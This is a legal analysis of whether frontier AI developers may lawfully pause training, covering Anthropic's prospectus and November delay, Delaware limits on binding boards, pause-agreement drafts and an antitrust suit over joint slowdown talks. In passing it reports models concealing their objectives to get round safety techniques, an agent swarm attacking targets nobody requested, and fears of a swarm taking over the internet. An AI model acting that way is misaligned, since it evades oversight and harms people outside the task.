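Anthropic gave investors a good deal of warning, so a shareholder who complains about a pause will have to explain why she bought the shares. On the cover of its prospectus, the company described its governance as "novel" and said it is required to balance investors' financial interests against the interests of others. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company also warned that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

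Anthropic also said it decides case by case whether to develop and release a model. Its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use, according to Sharma. An investor who read that would have difficulty claiming later that a delay was a complete surprise.

The prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also said that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. These passages would help any company's directors defend a pause on financial grounds, since an uninsurable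 accident could wipe out the shareholders' investment.

An amended filing on November 2 gave investors a better idea of what a pause might cost. Third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, mostly because it rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice. It also had purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these obligations run over the next two decades.

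Spread evenly over twenty years, those commitments would come to about $45 billion a year, or $5 billion for a six-week delay. The actual payments will not be even, and computers not training a new model can serve customers or run safety tests. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. At the same rough average, 90 days would cost about $11 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, so it could pay for a pause of several months.

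In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This means its models might soon speed up its research enough to trigger extra safety rules. The delay came four weeks later, but Amodei did not give this as the reason.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus nevertheless played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. If he is right, investors may have expected the company to sacrifice less than it was prepared to. That would not affect the board's power under company law to pause, but it could matter under securities law.

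### From the dropped commitment to the delay

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

In the current version, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments, and the plans based on them, are adequate. Both the board and the trust must approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk other AI systems already create. The company has thus left room for the reasoning that a lone pause achieves little if rivals carry on, subject to that approval.

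The old commitment would have been difficult to enforce because Anthropic, much like OpenAI with its promise to stop competing, made it to the world at large. Dropping it probably mattered more for what the company could truthfully tell investors nine months later. If Anthropic had advertised a firm promise to stop in its prospectus and then kept going, it would have risked lawsuits.

On November 30, Anthropic delayed a training run, though it had not promised to do so. Amodei said publicly that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to strengthen its security and to improve alignment, which is how reliably a model acts in line with human values and intentions. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In a September essay, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down.

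In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". None of his three reasons is a duty to shareholders. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

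He does offer something close to a business case for restraint. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, careful behaviour helps Anthropic to hire, and an ordinary board could cite that benefit too. But he cannot easily separate this effect from the appeal of the company's success and its stock.

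The shares jumped on the news, so the delay did not test how directors would behave if investors objected. Investors may have liked the extra security, or may have thought that six weeks would cost little. They could also have been reacting to other parts of a long essay about regulation.

The safety gain was apparently small too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI may advance, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its rivals had not agreed to wait. Time spent protecting the company's systems from theft could still be worthwhile even if the industry hardly slowed down. A shareholder who cited the estimate to argue that the company was giving up six weeks for nothing would have to persuade a judge, under section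 365(b), that no person of ordinary, sound judgment could consider that time worthwhile.

### Saying nothing and saying half

A listed company may pause for any reason that company law allows, but securities law separately prohibits it from misleading the people who buy and sell its shares.

The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements and half-truths about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It applies only if the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Staying silent is usually lawful. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, where a company says nothing on the subject.

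Courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A training delay of a few days would seldom be material, but a one-year halt would be at a company whose value depends largely on models it has not yet built.

Suppose a board votes on Monday for such a halt, and on Wednesday the finance chief tells analysts that the next model is on schedule. Investors who bought shares on Thursday could sue for their losses when the truth came out. If the finance chief had declined to discuss the schedule, the company could probably have kept quiet for a while, though not past its next quarterly report, which must describe known developments likely to have a material effect on its results. In the meantime, executives who knew about the halt could not sell their shares, and the company could not tell a favoured fund about it privately.

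The law is stricter about a prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over a material misstatement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic announced its delay only eleven days after it listed. If it had already decided to postpone the training run when it issued the prospectus, an investor could argue that saying models *might* be delayed was misleading. Facebook's shareholders made a similar argument about Cambridge Analytica. The company had warned that users' data could be misused, and the shareholders said this had already happened. A federal appeals court let that claim proceed in 2023.

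If Anthropic chose the delay after it listed, that argument fails. Even if the decision came earlier, the argument would be weak. A six-week delay may not be material, and buyers whose shares rose on the news would have trouble showing that it lost them money.

Amodei's statement that the company "would stop" is also unlikely to create liability, because judges tend to regard broad declarations of principle as too vague for investors to rely on. A specific claim is riskier. If a developer told investors that it never releases a model without a certain test, then skipped the test to meet a deadline, investors could sue if the shares fell when this came to light. Securities law therefore gives some legal force to safety promises that nobody could enforce directly, although it compensates shareholders rather than anyone the model harms.

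Directors of an ordinary corporation can face a conflict between company law and securities law. To defend a pause in the Court of Chancery, they need a reason tied to shareholders' long-term value, which tempts a board that is really acting for humanity to announce a commercial reason instead. If investors relied on that false explanation, they could bring a securities suit. Anthropic's directors have much less cause to give a false reason, because their company's legal form lets them lawfully state the real one. This practical advantage would be greatest in a long pause, when the board would have to explain itself every quarter.

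### Ben & Jerry's and the critics

Critics doubt that Anthropic will use this freedom when it matters. On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week, included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitment Anthropic had dropped in February.

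The prospectus gives the accusation some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Having told investors this, the board would find it very awkward to stop that research. Still, the critics object to what Anthropic chooses to do. If they are right, its directors could lawfully slow down further but don't want to.

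Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of the duty to balance will come when the public benefit is costly. Anthropic's delay was not that test, because it raised the share price. Kreps also said that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they are building is good for humanity. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and offer little guidance.

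The statute does little to answer her. Under section 366, a public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit. But the board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and an outside certificate is optional. The experts who call the duty loose are right, but the looseness also protects a board that pauses, because a judge can't easily find that a pause violates the required balance when the law doesn't define that balance exactly.

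Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter have almost the opposite worry, that people appointed to guard a mission may use their power rashly and defeat their own purpose. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its whole ice cream business.

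Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. He prefers Anthropic's trust because, in the version he studied, investors could abolish it. He told Gioino that he therefore expects the trustees to drop any plan that investors strongly dislike.

A sudden pause could backfire in a similar way, by driving staff and customers to a less careful rival. But the comparison with Ben & Jerry's is limited, because that company's independent directors could impose costs on a parent company whose other products had nothing to do with their cause, whereas a dangerous model threatens Anthropic's own business. Unilever's fall in value over several months may also have had other causes. Anyone who wants a long pause can take little comfort from Fried's defence of the trust, since guardians who retreat whenever investors object would abandon the pause just when it became expensive.

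If insiders now hold the power to overrule the trust, his defence is also out of date, because outside investors can no longer frighten the trustees in the way he described, although the founders might be able to.

Some observers are more hopeful. Gadinis thinks that being listed will make Anthropic more open, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to keep their trust. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen. He also called it "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five trustees, whom the founders initially helped select. He found no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

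For now, the founders' views count for more than the trustees'. Mowshowitz expects the trust to effectively run the company once enough of the founders have left. He doubts it is ready, because it still looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

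## Moelis: whether a board may bind itself by contract

Anthropic chose its November delay on its own and can end it whenever it likes. An agreed pause, by contrast, requires each developer to promise that it will stay stopped even if its directors change their minds or its shareholders elect new directors. Delaware companies can make many kinds of binding promises, but the law limits how far a board may sign away its own power to decide.

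### Ken Moelis and his eighteen consents

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board manages the corporation or directs its management, except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. An ordinary contract can't create such an exception, so a shareholder, or a later board that regrets the contract, can ask a court to strike it down if it takes too much power from the board.

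In April 2014, the day before shares in his investment bank began trading, Ken Moelis signed such a contract with the company. It required the board to get his written consent before taking eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, paying a dividend, adopting a budget, removing a senior officer and changing the company's name. Moelis could also name a majority of the directors, and the board had to recommend his candidates to shareholders. His share of the votes later fell from about 97 percent to 40 percent, but the agreement had no fixed end date and the board could not cancel it.

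Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, struck down most of these terms. He wrote that, with so many consents to obtain, "the Board is not really a board". He applied a test from 1956, under which a contract is invalid if it removes directors' duty to use their own judgment "in a very substantial way". Moelis could have had nearly all of this lawfully, he said, through its charter or a single "golden share" carrying the same rights. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust hold their powers through special shares, which is legally much safer than a side agreement.

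### Bricks and bottles

The bank had argued that its agreement should be treated like any other contract. A company that agrees to buy from only one supplier cannot buy from another, and nobody thinks that is unlawful.

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996) gives the argument some support. James Donald ran DSC Communications, a telecommunications equipment maker. Under his contract, he could treat himself as dismissed if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his work. He could then collect up to six and a half years' salary, at more than $650,000 a year, plus bonuses and medical cover for life. A shareholder claimed that the directors had abdicated because the payout made it too expensive to overrule him. The court disagreed, reasoning that decisions normally limit what a board can do later. A board that decides to make bricks,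 for example, will find it harder to switch to bottles.

By the same logic, a board that agrees to a halt is using its power rather than giving it up. But an agreement can be open to challenge if it makes changing course too expensive. In 2023 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed against the medical technology company Masimo over a payment of as much as $1 billion that its chief executive could receive if a third of the board changed. A pause agreement that made a $1 trillion company pay its rivals $500 billion for leaving early would invite a similar challenge.

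Laster accepted the point about bricks but thought that courts could still tell a supply contract from Moelis's agreement, much as people can tell a housecat from a lion. In his reading of the cases, a judge first asks whether a term belongs to the company's internal governance, and applies the 1956 test only if it does. He listed seven signs, all matters of degree. The main ones can be set beside a pause agreement:

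| Sign | Commercial contract | Governance arrangement | Pause agreement between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party | Supplier, customer or lender | Shareholder, director or officer | Rival companies |
| Purpose | A trade, with some terms to protect it | Deciding who controls the company | Each stops training in return for the others stopping |
| Usual remedy | Damages | A court order | Depends on the draft |
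| Duration | Limited, or the company can end it | Long or indefinite, and hard to end | Depends on the draft |

A pause agreement looks mostly commercial, because the other parties are outsiders and each developer gets something valuable. In the earlier example, a pause cost the company $40 billion if it stopped alone and $10 billion if its rivals stopped too, so their promises were worth $30 billion to it. The agreement's purpose is harder to describe as commercial. A loan agreement may restrict dividends so that the lender gets its money back, but in a pause agreement the parties exchange only restrictions. A shareholder could argue that such a contract does nothing except hand control of the company's main activity to competitors.

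### Promises that conflict with directors' duties

In 1993 Paramount agreed to merge with Viacom. It promised not to seek other offers, with some exceptions, and to pay Viacom $100 million if the deal fell through, according to Quimbee's *Paramount Communications Inc. v. QVC Network Inc*. When the television company QVC made a rival bid, Viacom insisted on its rights under the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Paramount Communications Inc. v. QVC Network Inc* (Veasey, 1994). It held that the directors "could not contract away their fiduciary obligations", so Viacom had never acquired a right to enforce the promise not to seek other offers.

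Delaware judges have not read this literally. If they did, directors could leave any contract that had become a bad deal for shareholders, and nobody would trust a developer's promise to pause. Laster explains that directors do not have "Houdini-like powers" to escape valid contracts just because circumstances have changed. The contract in *QVC* concerned the sale of the company, where the duty to get the best price is strictest.

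Courts should therefore examine the directors' conduct at the time they signed. If the directors agreed to a pause carelessly or for a disloyal reason, and a rival knowingly helped them, a court could take away the rival's rights under the contract. Each developer thus has a selfish reason to check that the other boards studied the agreement properly.

### The new statute and the appeal

Laster's ruling alarmed companies with similar agreements, and the legislature responded within five months. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18) to the corporation law. Zeberkiewicz (2024), in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, explains that the section covers contracts signed before or after August 1, 2024, but not lawsuits already pending on that date, so it did not apply to the Moelis case.

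Despite section 141(a), the section lets a company promise its current or prospective shareholders that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone else's consent. The terms must be ones a charter could lawfully contain. But the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* covers contracts with shareholders "in its or their capacity as such", and most frontier developers are not shareholders in one another. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, but it would enter a pause agreement as a competitor rather than as a shareholder, and so would a rival that bought one share just to qualify.

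A developer could instead make the promise to a shareholder who wants the pause. For example, OpenAI could contract with its own foundation not to start a large training run without the approval of an outside safety body. Section 122(18) seems to allow this, since the contract can require the consent of almost anyone. But rivals would have little reason to rely on the contract, because the company and its shareholder could normally agree to cancel it at any time.

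In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, but only because the shareholder had sued too late. He had waited nine years after the bank disclosed the agreement (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Laster had considered the terms void, in which case no delay could have barred the challenge. The Supreme Court held that they were at most voidable, because the bank could have put them in its charter, and a company can ratify a voidable act. It did not decide whether the terms broke section 141(a).

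Laster's distinction between commercial and governance contracts is still useful, but the higher court has neither approved nor rejected it. The deadline that the plaintiff missed in Moelis would not protect a new pause agreement, since a shareholder could easily sue while the pause was in effect.

### Three drafts of a pause agreement

Suppose several Delaware developers want to pause together, and that competition law permits it. Their lawyers prepare three drafts.

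Under the six-month halt, each company promises not to start a training run above a stated size. An auditor inspects every company's computing records, and if it finds that one has broken the promise, the others may leave on a week's notice. This contract has most of the signs of a commercial one, since it lasts a short time, covers one activity, and lets the board respond if the bargain fails. It should commit the company not to start a run, rather than commit the board not to vote for one, because Delaware courts are especially hostile to terms that bind directors directly.

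The short duration helps, but does not by itself make the agreement safe. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that stopped newly elected directors from removing a poison pill for just six months. The board of Quickturn, a technology company, had adopted the defence to frustrate a hostile bidder, and it prevented the new directors from negotiating a sale. A pause agreement leaves a new board free to sell the company, although the buyer would have to respect the contract. But a board that signed one days before an election it expected to lose would look as if it were trying to restrict its successors, as Quickturn's board did.

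The draft with an open-ended halt, under which the companies stop until an independent council of scientists declares that training is safe, is much more vulnerable to legal challenge. In a 1997 case, a company had contracted with a manager to run its only asset, a casino. The directors could not end the contract unless a lawyer advised that their fiduciary duties required it. The Court of Chancery allowed a shareholder's challenge to proceed because the lawyer, not the board, would make the decision. A council that decides when a developer may resume its main activity has at least as much power as that lawyer.

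The companies could respond by citing section 122(11), which lets a corporation join others in any arrangement that it could carry out by itself, even if this means sharing or delegating control. A developer can halt its own training, so it can arguably do so jointly with others. But section 122(11), unlike section 122(18), does not expressly override section 141(a), and a cautious lawyer would not rely on it to justify a halt that might never end.

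The draft is easy to repair. The council could publish its findings and leave each board to decide, since Delaware judges have allowed directors to take an outsider's recommendation as long as the directors make the final choice. The companies could also put the council's power in their charters, which would require a shareholder vote. Becoming a public benefit corporation would give directors better reasons for signing, but it would not solve the problem, because section 141(a) governs who makes the decision and also applies to public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

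The pledge is a joint public statement that each company intends to pause while the others do. It states that nobody may enforce it. It doesn't conflict with Section 141(a), because every board can change its mind at any time. That makes it the safest draft under company law, though a company that secretly resumed training while telling investors it had stopped could still face a securities suit. It is also the weakest draft, because a company could drop it as freely as Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause.

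The six-month halt is the safest draft that puts the companies under any legal obligation, and probably the most useful of the three. Its main weakness is that it ends on a set date, so the developers could spend the six months buying chips and preparing larger runs, then all start at once. If the safety work was unfinished, each board could vote to renew the agreement for another six months. This keeps the decision with the directors, but it also gives every company a chance to refuse every six months.

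### Whether an exit clause makes the promise worthless

A developer that is giving up billions may object that a promise with an exit is hardly a promise, and that if company law requires the exit, no board can give its rivals a commitment of any value.

This would be true of a fiduciary out, a clause that lets a board leave an agreement whenever it thinks its fiduciary duties require it to. The first time training looked very profitable, the board could say that its duty to shareholders obliged it to leave. In *Omnicare*, a divided 2003 decision, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors selling a company needed an effective fiduciary out. But that case concerned a merger in which the votes were already committed, and many lawyers have criticised the decision. Nothing in *Grimes* requires a fiduciary out in an ordinary commercial contract, so an agreement to halt for six months probably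 doesn't need one.

By contrast, a right to leave only if a rival cheats makes the promise more credible. Suppose one company secretly restarts training on the first day. If the others must stay stopped for all six months, the cheat gains a six-month lead, and each of the others might lose the full $40 billion cost of pausing alone. If the auditor discovers the cheating after a month and the others leave, each loses only about $7 billion, assuming the cost builds up evenly, and the cheat gains a month at most. Developers therefore have less reason to cheat and less reason to fear signing.

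The exit would also do more than a court could, because a lawsuit would probably outlast the pause and damages for falling behind in research are hard to calculate. The companies could agree in advance that a court should order a company that breaks the agreement to stop, but the stronger that remedy is, the more the contract resembles a governance arrangement. A moderate fee for leaving without cause raises fewer problems, because a board that can afford to pay it is still free to leave.

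This arrangement depends on accurate verification. If the auditor misses a secret training run, the honest companies never gain the right to leave, and they stay paused while the cheater trains. Training runs are easy to hide, and an auditor that sees only the records a company chooses to show it will not find a secret one. A false alarm could end the pause for everyone, so the accused company should have a few days to respond before anyone leaves. Letting the auditor establish the facts about a rival does not take the decision away from the board, because the directors still choose whether to leave.

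## The 2026 slowdown talks: competition law and agreements between rivals

Company law permits a short, carefully drafted pause agreement, but competition law (antitrust law in the United States), which limits what rivals may promise one another, could still make it illegal. Frontier developers ran into this problem in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed that they slow down together and subscribers sued four of them within a week.

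### From an essay to a lawsuit in six days

On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on developers to slow how fast they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

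Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the US government mediate between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (reported in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

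Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

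Officials in Washington were less welcoming. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, was also doubtful, and the administration dismissed the companies' appeal as "moat-digging", or protecting their own lead. On September 17, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense policy bill. The exemption had not become law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have one.

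On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They are asking for triple damages, a court order ending the alleged agreement and a jury trial. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

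Eleven days after the suit, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight in the accord, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by the board. The accord has no legal force. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that it left open the possibility of later legislation.

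The accord is about checking models, and none of those layers calls for developers to train more slowly or hold a model back. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei noted in November that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators, the first and legally easiest part of his plan.

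A voluntary accord could not protect the companies from an antitrust suit, even if the president signed it. In the 1930s a group of oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval gave them no immunity. Congress can grant an exemption, and a few existing statutes let officials approve particular kinds of cooperation if they follow the procedure in the statute.

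### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the courts have applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. A claimant has to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

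An agreement need not be written down or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a chain of cinemas sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He asked them to make other cinemas charge higher prices for films his chain had already shown. The distributors largely did so, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew that all eight had received the request and that the plan would work only if the others joined in.

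Similar behaviour alone does not prove an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies were staying out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have decided by itself that expansion was not worth the money. A parallel pause without an agreement is therefore lawful. But if executives had met beforehand to discuss their schedules, a jury might not believe that the timing was a coincidence.

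The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under its own statute without proving that anyone accepted it. Valassis was one of two American publishers of the coupon booklets that come with newspapers. On a call with analysts in 2004, its chief executive said it would stop undercutting the other publisher if that publisher did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if others verifiably did so was also conditional on what others did, but it concerned safety rather than prices and was part of a public argument about policy.

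Courts condemn some agreements without asking whether they did any harm, including agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Limits on output are included because they raise prices. If every oil company agrees to pump a tenth less, drivers pay more even if the companies never discussed prices. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that their motives were good.

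For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which usually has three stages. The claimant must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies then try to show that it also benefits competition, for example by letting them offer a product that none of them could offer alone. If they succeed, the claimant can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

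A promise not to train large models looks much like a limit on output. A lawyer for the developers would reply that training is research, that the companies would go on selling their existing models without limit, and that courts condemn an agreement outright only when they have long experience with agreements of its kind and have found them nearly always harmful. No American court seems to have ruled on rivals who jointly postponed a product they considered dangerous. Because the question is new, a court would probably judge the agreement under the rule of reason, but the developers could still lose.

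| What the developers do | Is there an agreement? | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses for its own reasons | No | Lawful |
| Several pause at similar times without discussing it | No, though the timing may arouse suspicion | Lawful |
| They share methods for testing models | Yes | Rule of reason; usually lawful |
| They adopt a common safety test that each must pass before a release | Yes | Rule of reason; lawful if the test is objective and open to newcomers |
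| They promise one another not to train above a stated size for six months | Yes | Uncertain; a court might condemn it outright |
| They obey a federal statute that orders all of them to stop | No | Lawful |

### Engineers who would not discuss fees

The most awkward precedent for an agreed pause is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where a profession defended a restriction on competition on public safety grounds. The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. If the two could not then agree on a fee, the client had to start again with another engineer, so clients could not compare prices.

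The Justice Department sued. The society answered that clients would choose the cheapest bid and engineers would do careless work to keep their costs down, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The trial judge did not investigate whether this was true, because he thought it made no legal difference.

The Supreme Court agreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that rests on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided, by passing the Sherman Act, that competition produces better goods, including safer ones, as well as lower prices. Stevens reasoned that an industry that believes it is different should ask Congress for an exemption. All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban on discussing fees broke the law.

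The usual case for an agreed pause resembles the engineers' argument. Amodei argued that companies chasing revenue can be drawn into a "race to the bottom" that makes AI more dangerous. The engineers could have said the same about bridges. He may be right about AI, and the engineers may have been partly right too, but a company that relied on this argument in court would be making the one Stevens rejected.

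Developers can answer that the society's ban was absolute. It applied to simple and difficult jobs alike, however much the client knew about engineering. An agreement to hold back only models that fail a particular test would be much narrower. Developers can also point out that Stevens accepted that ethical rules can regulate and promote competition. A common test could do this by letting customers compare the safety of models, which they can hardly judge for themselves.

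The companies could also argue that the agreement benefits the market, because a catastrophe might destroy demand for AI or lead governments to shut down the whole industry, leaving no competition to protect. But a judge may see this as the bridge argument again. An agreement that lets each company go ahead once it meets the standard is easier to defend than one that stops everybody until a certain date, because the companies still compete to meet the standard sooner.

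### The carmakers and the smog

Another case concerned rivals who slowed down a technology together. In the early 1950s, when Los Angeles was suffering from smog, the American carmakers agreed to cooperate on devices to clean exhaust. They shared their patents royalty-free and presented the arrangement as a public service.

The Justice Department concluded that the carmakers had worked together to avoid competing on exhaust controls. In January 1969 it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the industry's trade association. It alleged that they had agreed to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted, so that no company would get ahead and force the others to spend money. In 1964, for instance, the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers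 found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about those controls. They also had to license their existing patents on the devices to anyone, free of charge.

The decree is a useful warning but a weak precedent. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the agreement was illegal outright or had to be weighed under the rule of reason. The carmakers also held back equipment that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back products that might endanger it. A judge weighing the effects of the two agreements would have good reason to treat them differently. But section 1 protects competition in both cases, and the government objected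 that each carmaker had given up the chance to be first.

The case also shows why officials distrust this kind of cooperation. The carmakers were the experts, and for years the public had little way to check their claim that they were moving as fast as they could. If frontier developers jointly announced that nobody could safely train a larger model before 2028, outsiders would have similar difficulty checking that claim. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company would help outsiders check it, provided they worked for someone other than the companies.

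### How strong the subscribers' case is

The complaint in *Buist* alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan reports that the subscribers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They do not have to, because sincere concern is no defence under *Professional Engineers*.

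*Interstate Circuit* gives a little support to a claim that the companies reached an agreement, because each chief executive knew that the others had seen the proposal and that it would work only if they all joined. But in that case the cinema manager had asked for specific terms, and the distributors then changed their practices. None of the published replies names a date, a size of training run or a rate of progress, and supporting a proposal to negotiate limits is not the same as accepting a limit. Lehane's remark that the companies had been working together for weeks is probably better evidence, depending on what they were working on. Work on methods for testing models would be harmless, but comparing release schedules would be a serious problem for the companies.

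The companies' later conduct is ambiguous. OpenAI paused some of its training in September and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but each gave its own security reasons. The subscribers will presumably argue that these decisions suggest an agreement to slow down, and the companies will cite *Twombly*, which held that parallel conduct alone is not enough to plead a conspiracy.

Stan describes the dispute over the waiver as central to the case. The subscribers argue that Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew the talks were legally risky, and that going ahead without one shows intent. A jury might find that persuasive, but it would be an unfortunate rule, because a company that raised a legal difficulty openly would be worse off than one that kept quiet.

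Damages would also be hard to prove. The subscribers would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement, and what the difference was worth to someone paying a monthly fee. The suit could easily fail for lack of a definite promise or a measurable loss. But the six-month halt in the previous section would include a definite written promise, so a victory in *Buist* should not reassure the developers much.

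Huamani reports that the subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. They could not easily have sued over that anyway, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that rivals may lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all", but he objects to letting the companies settle safety questions by private agreement.

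### Exemption, guidance or neither

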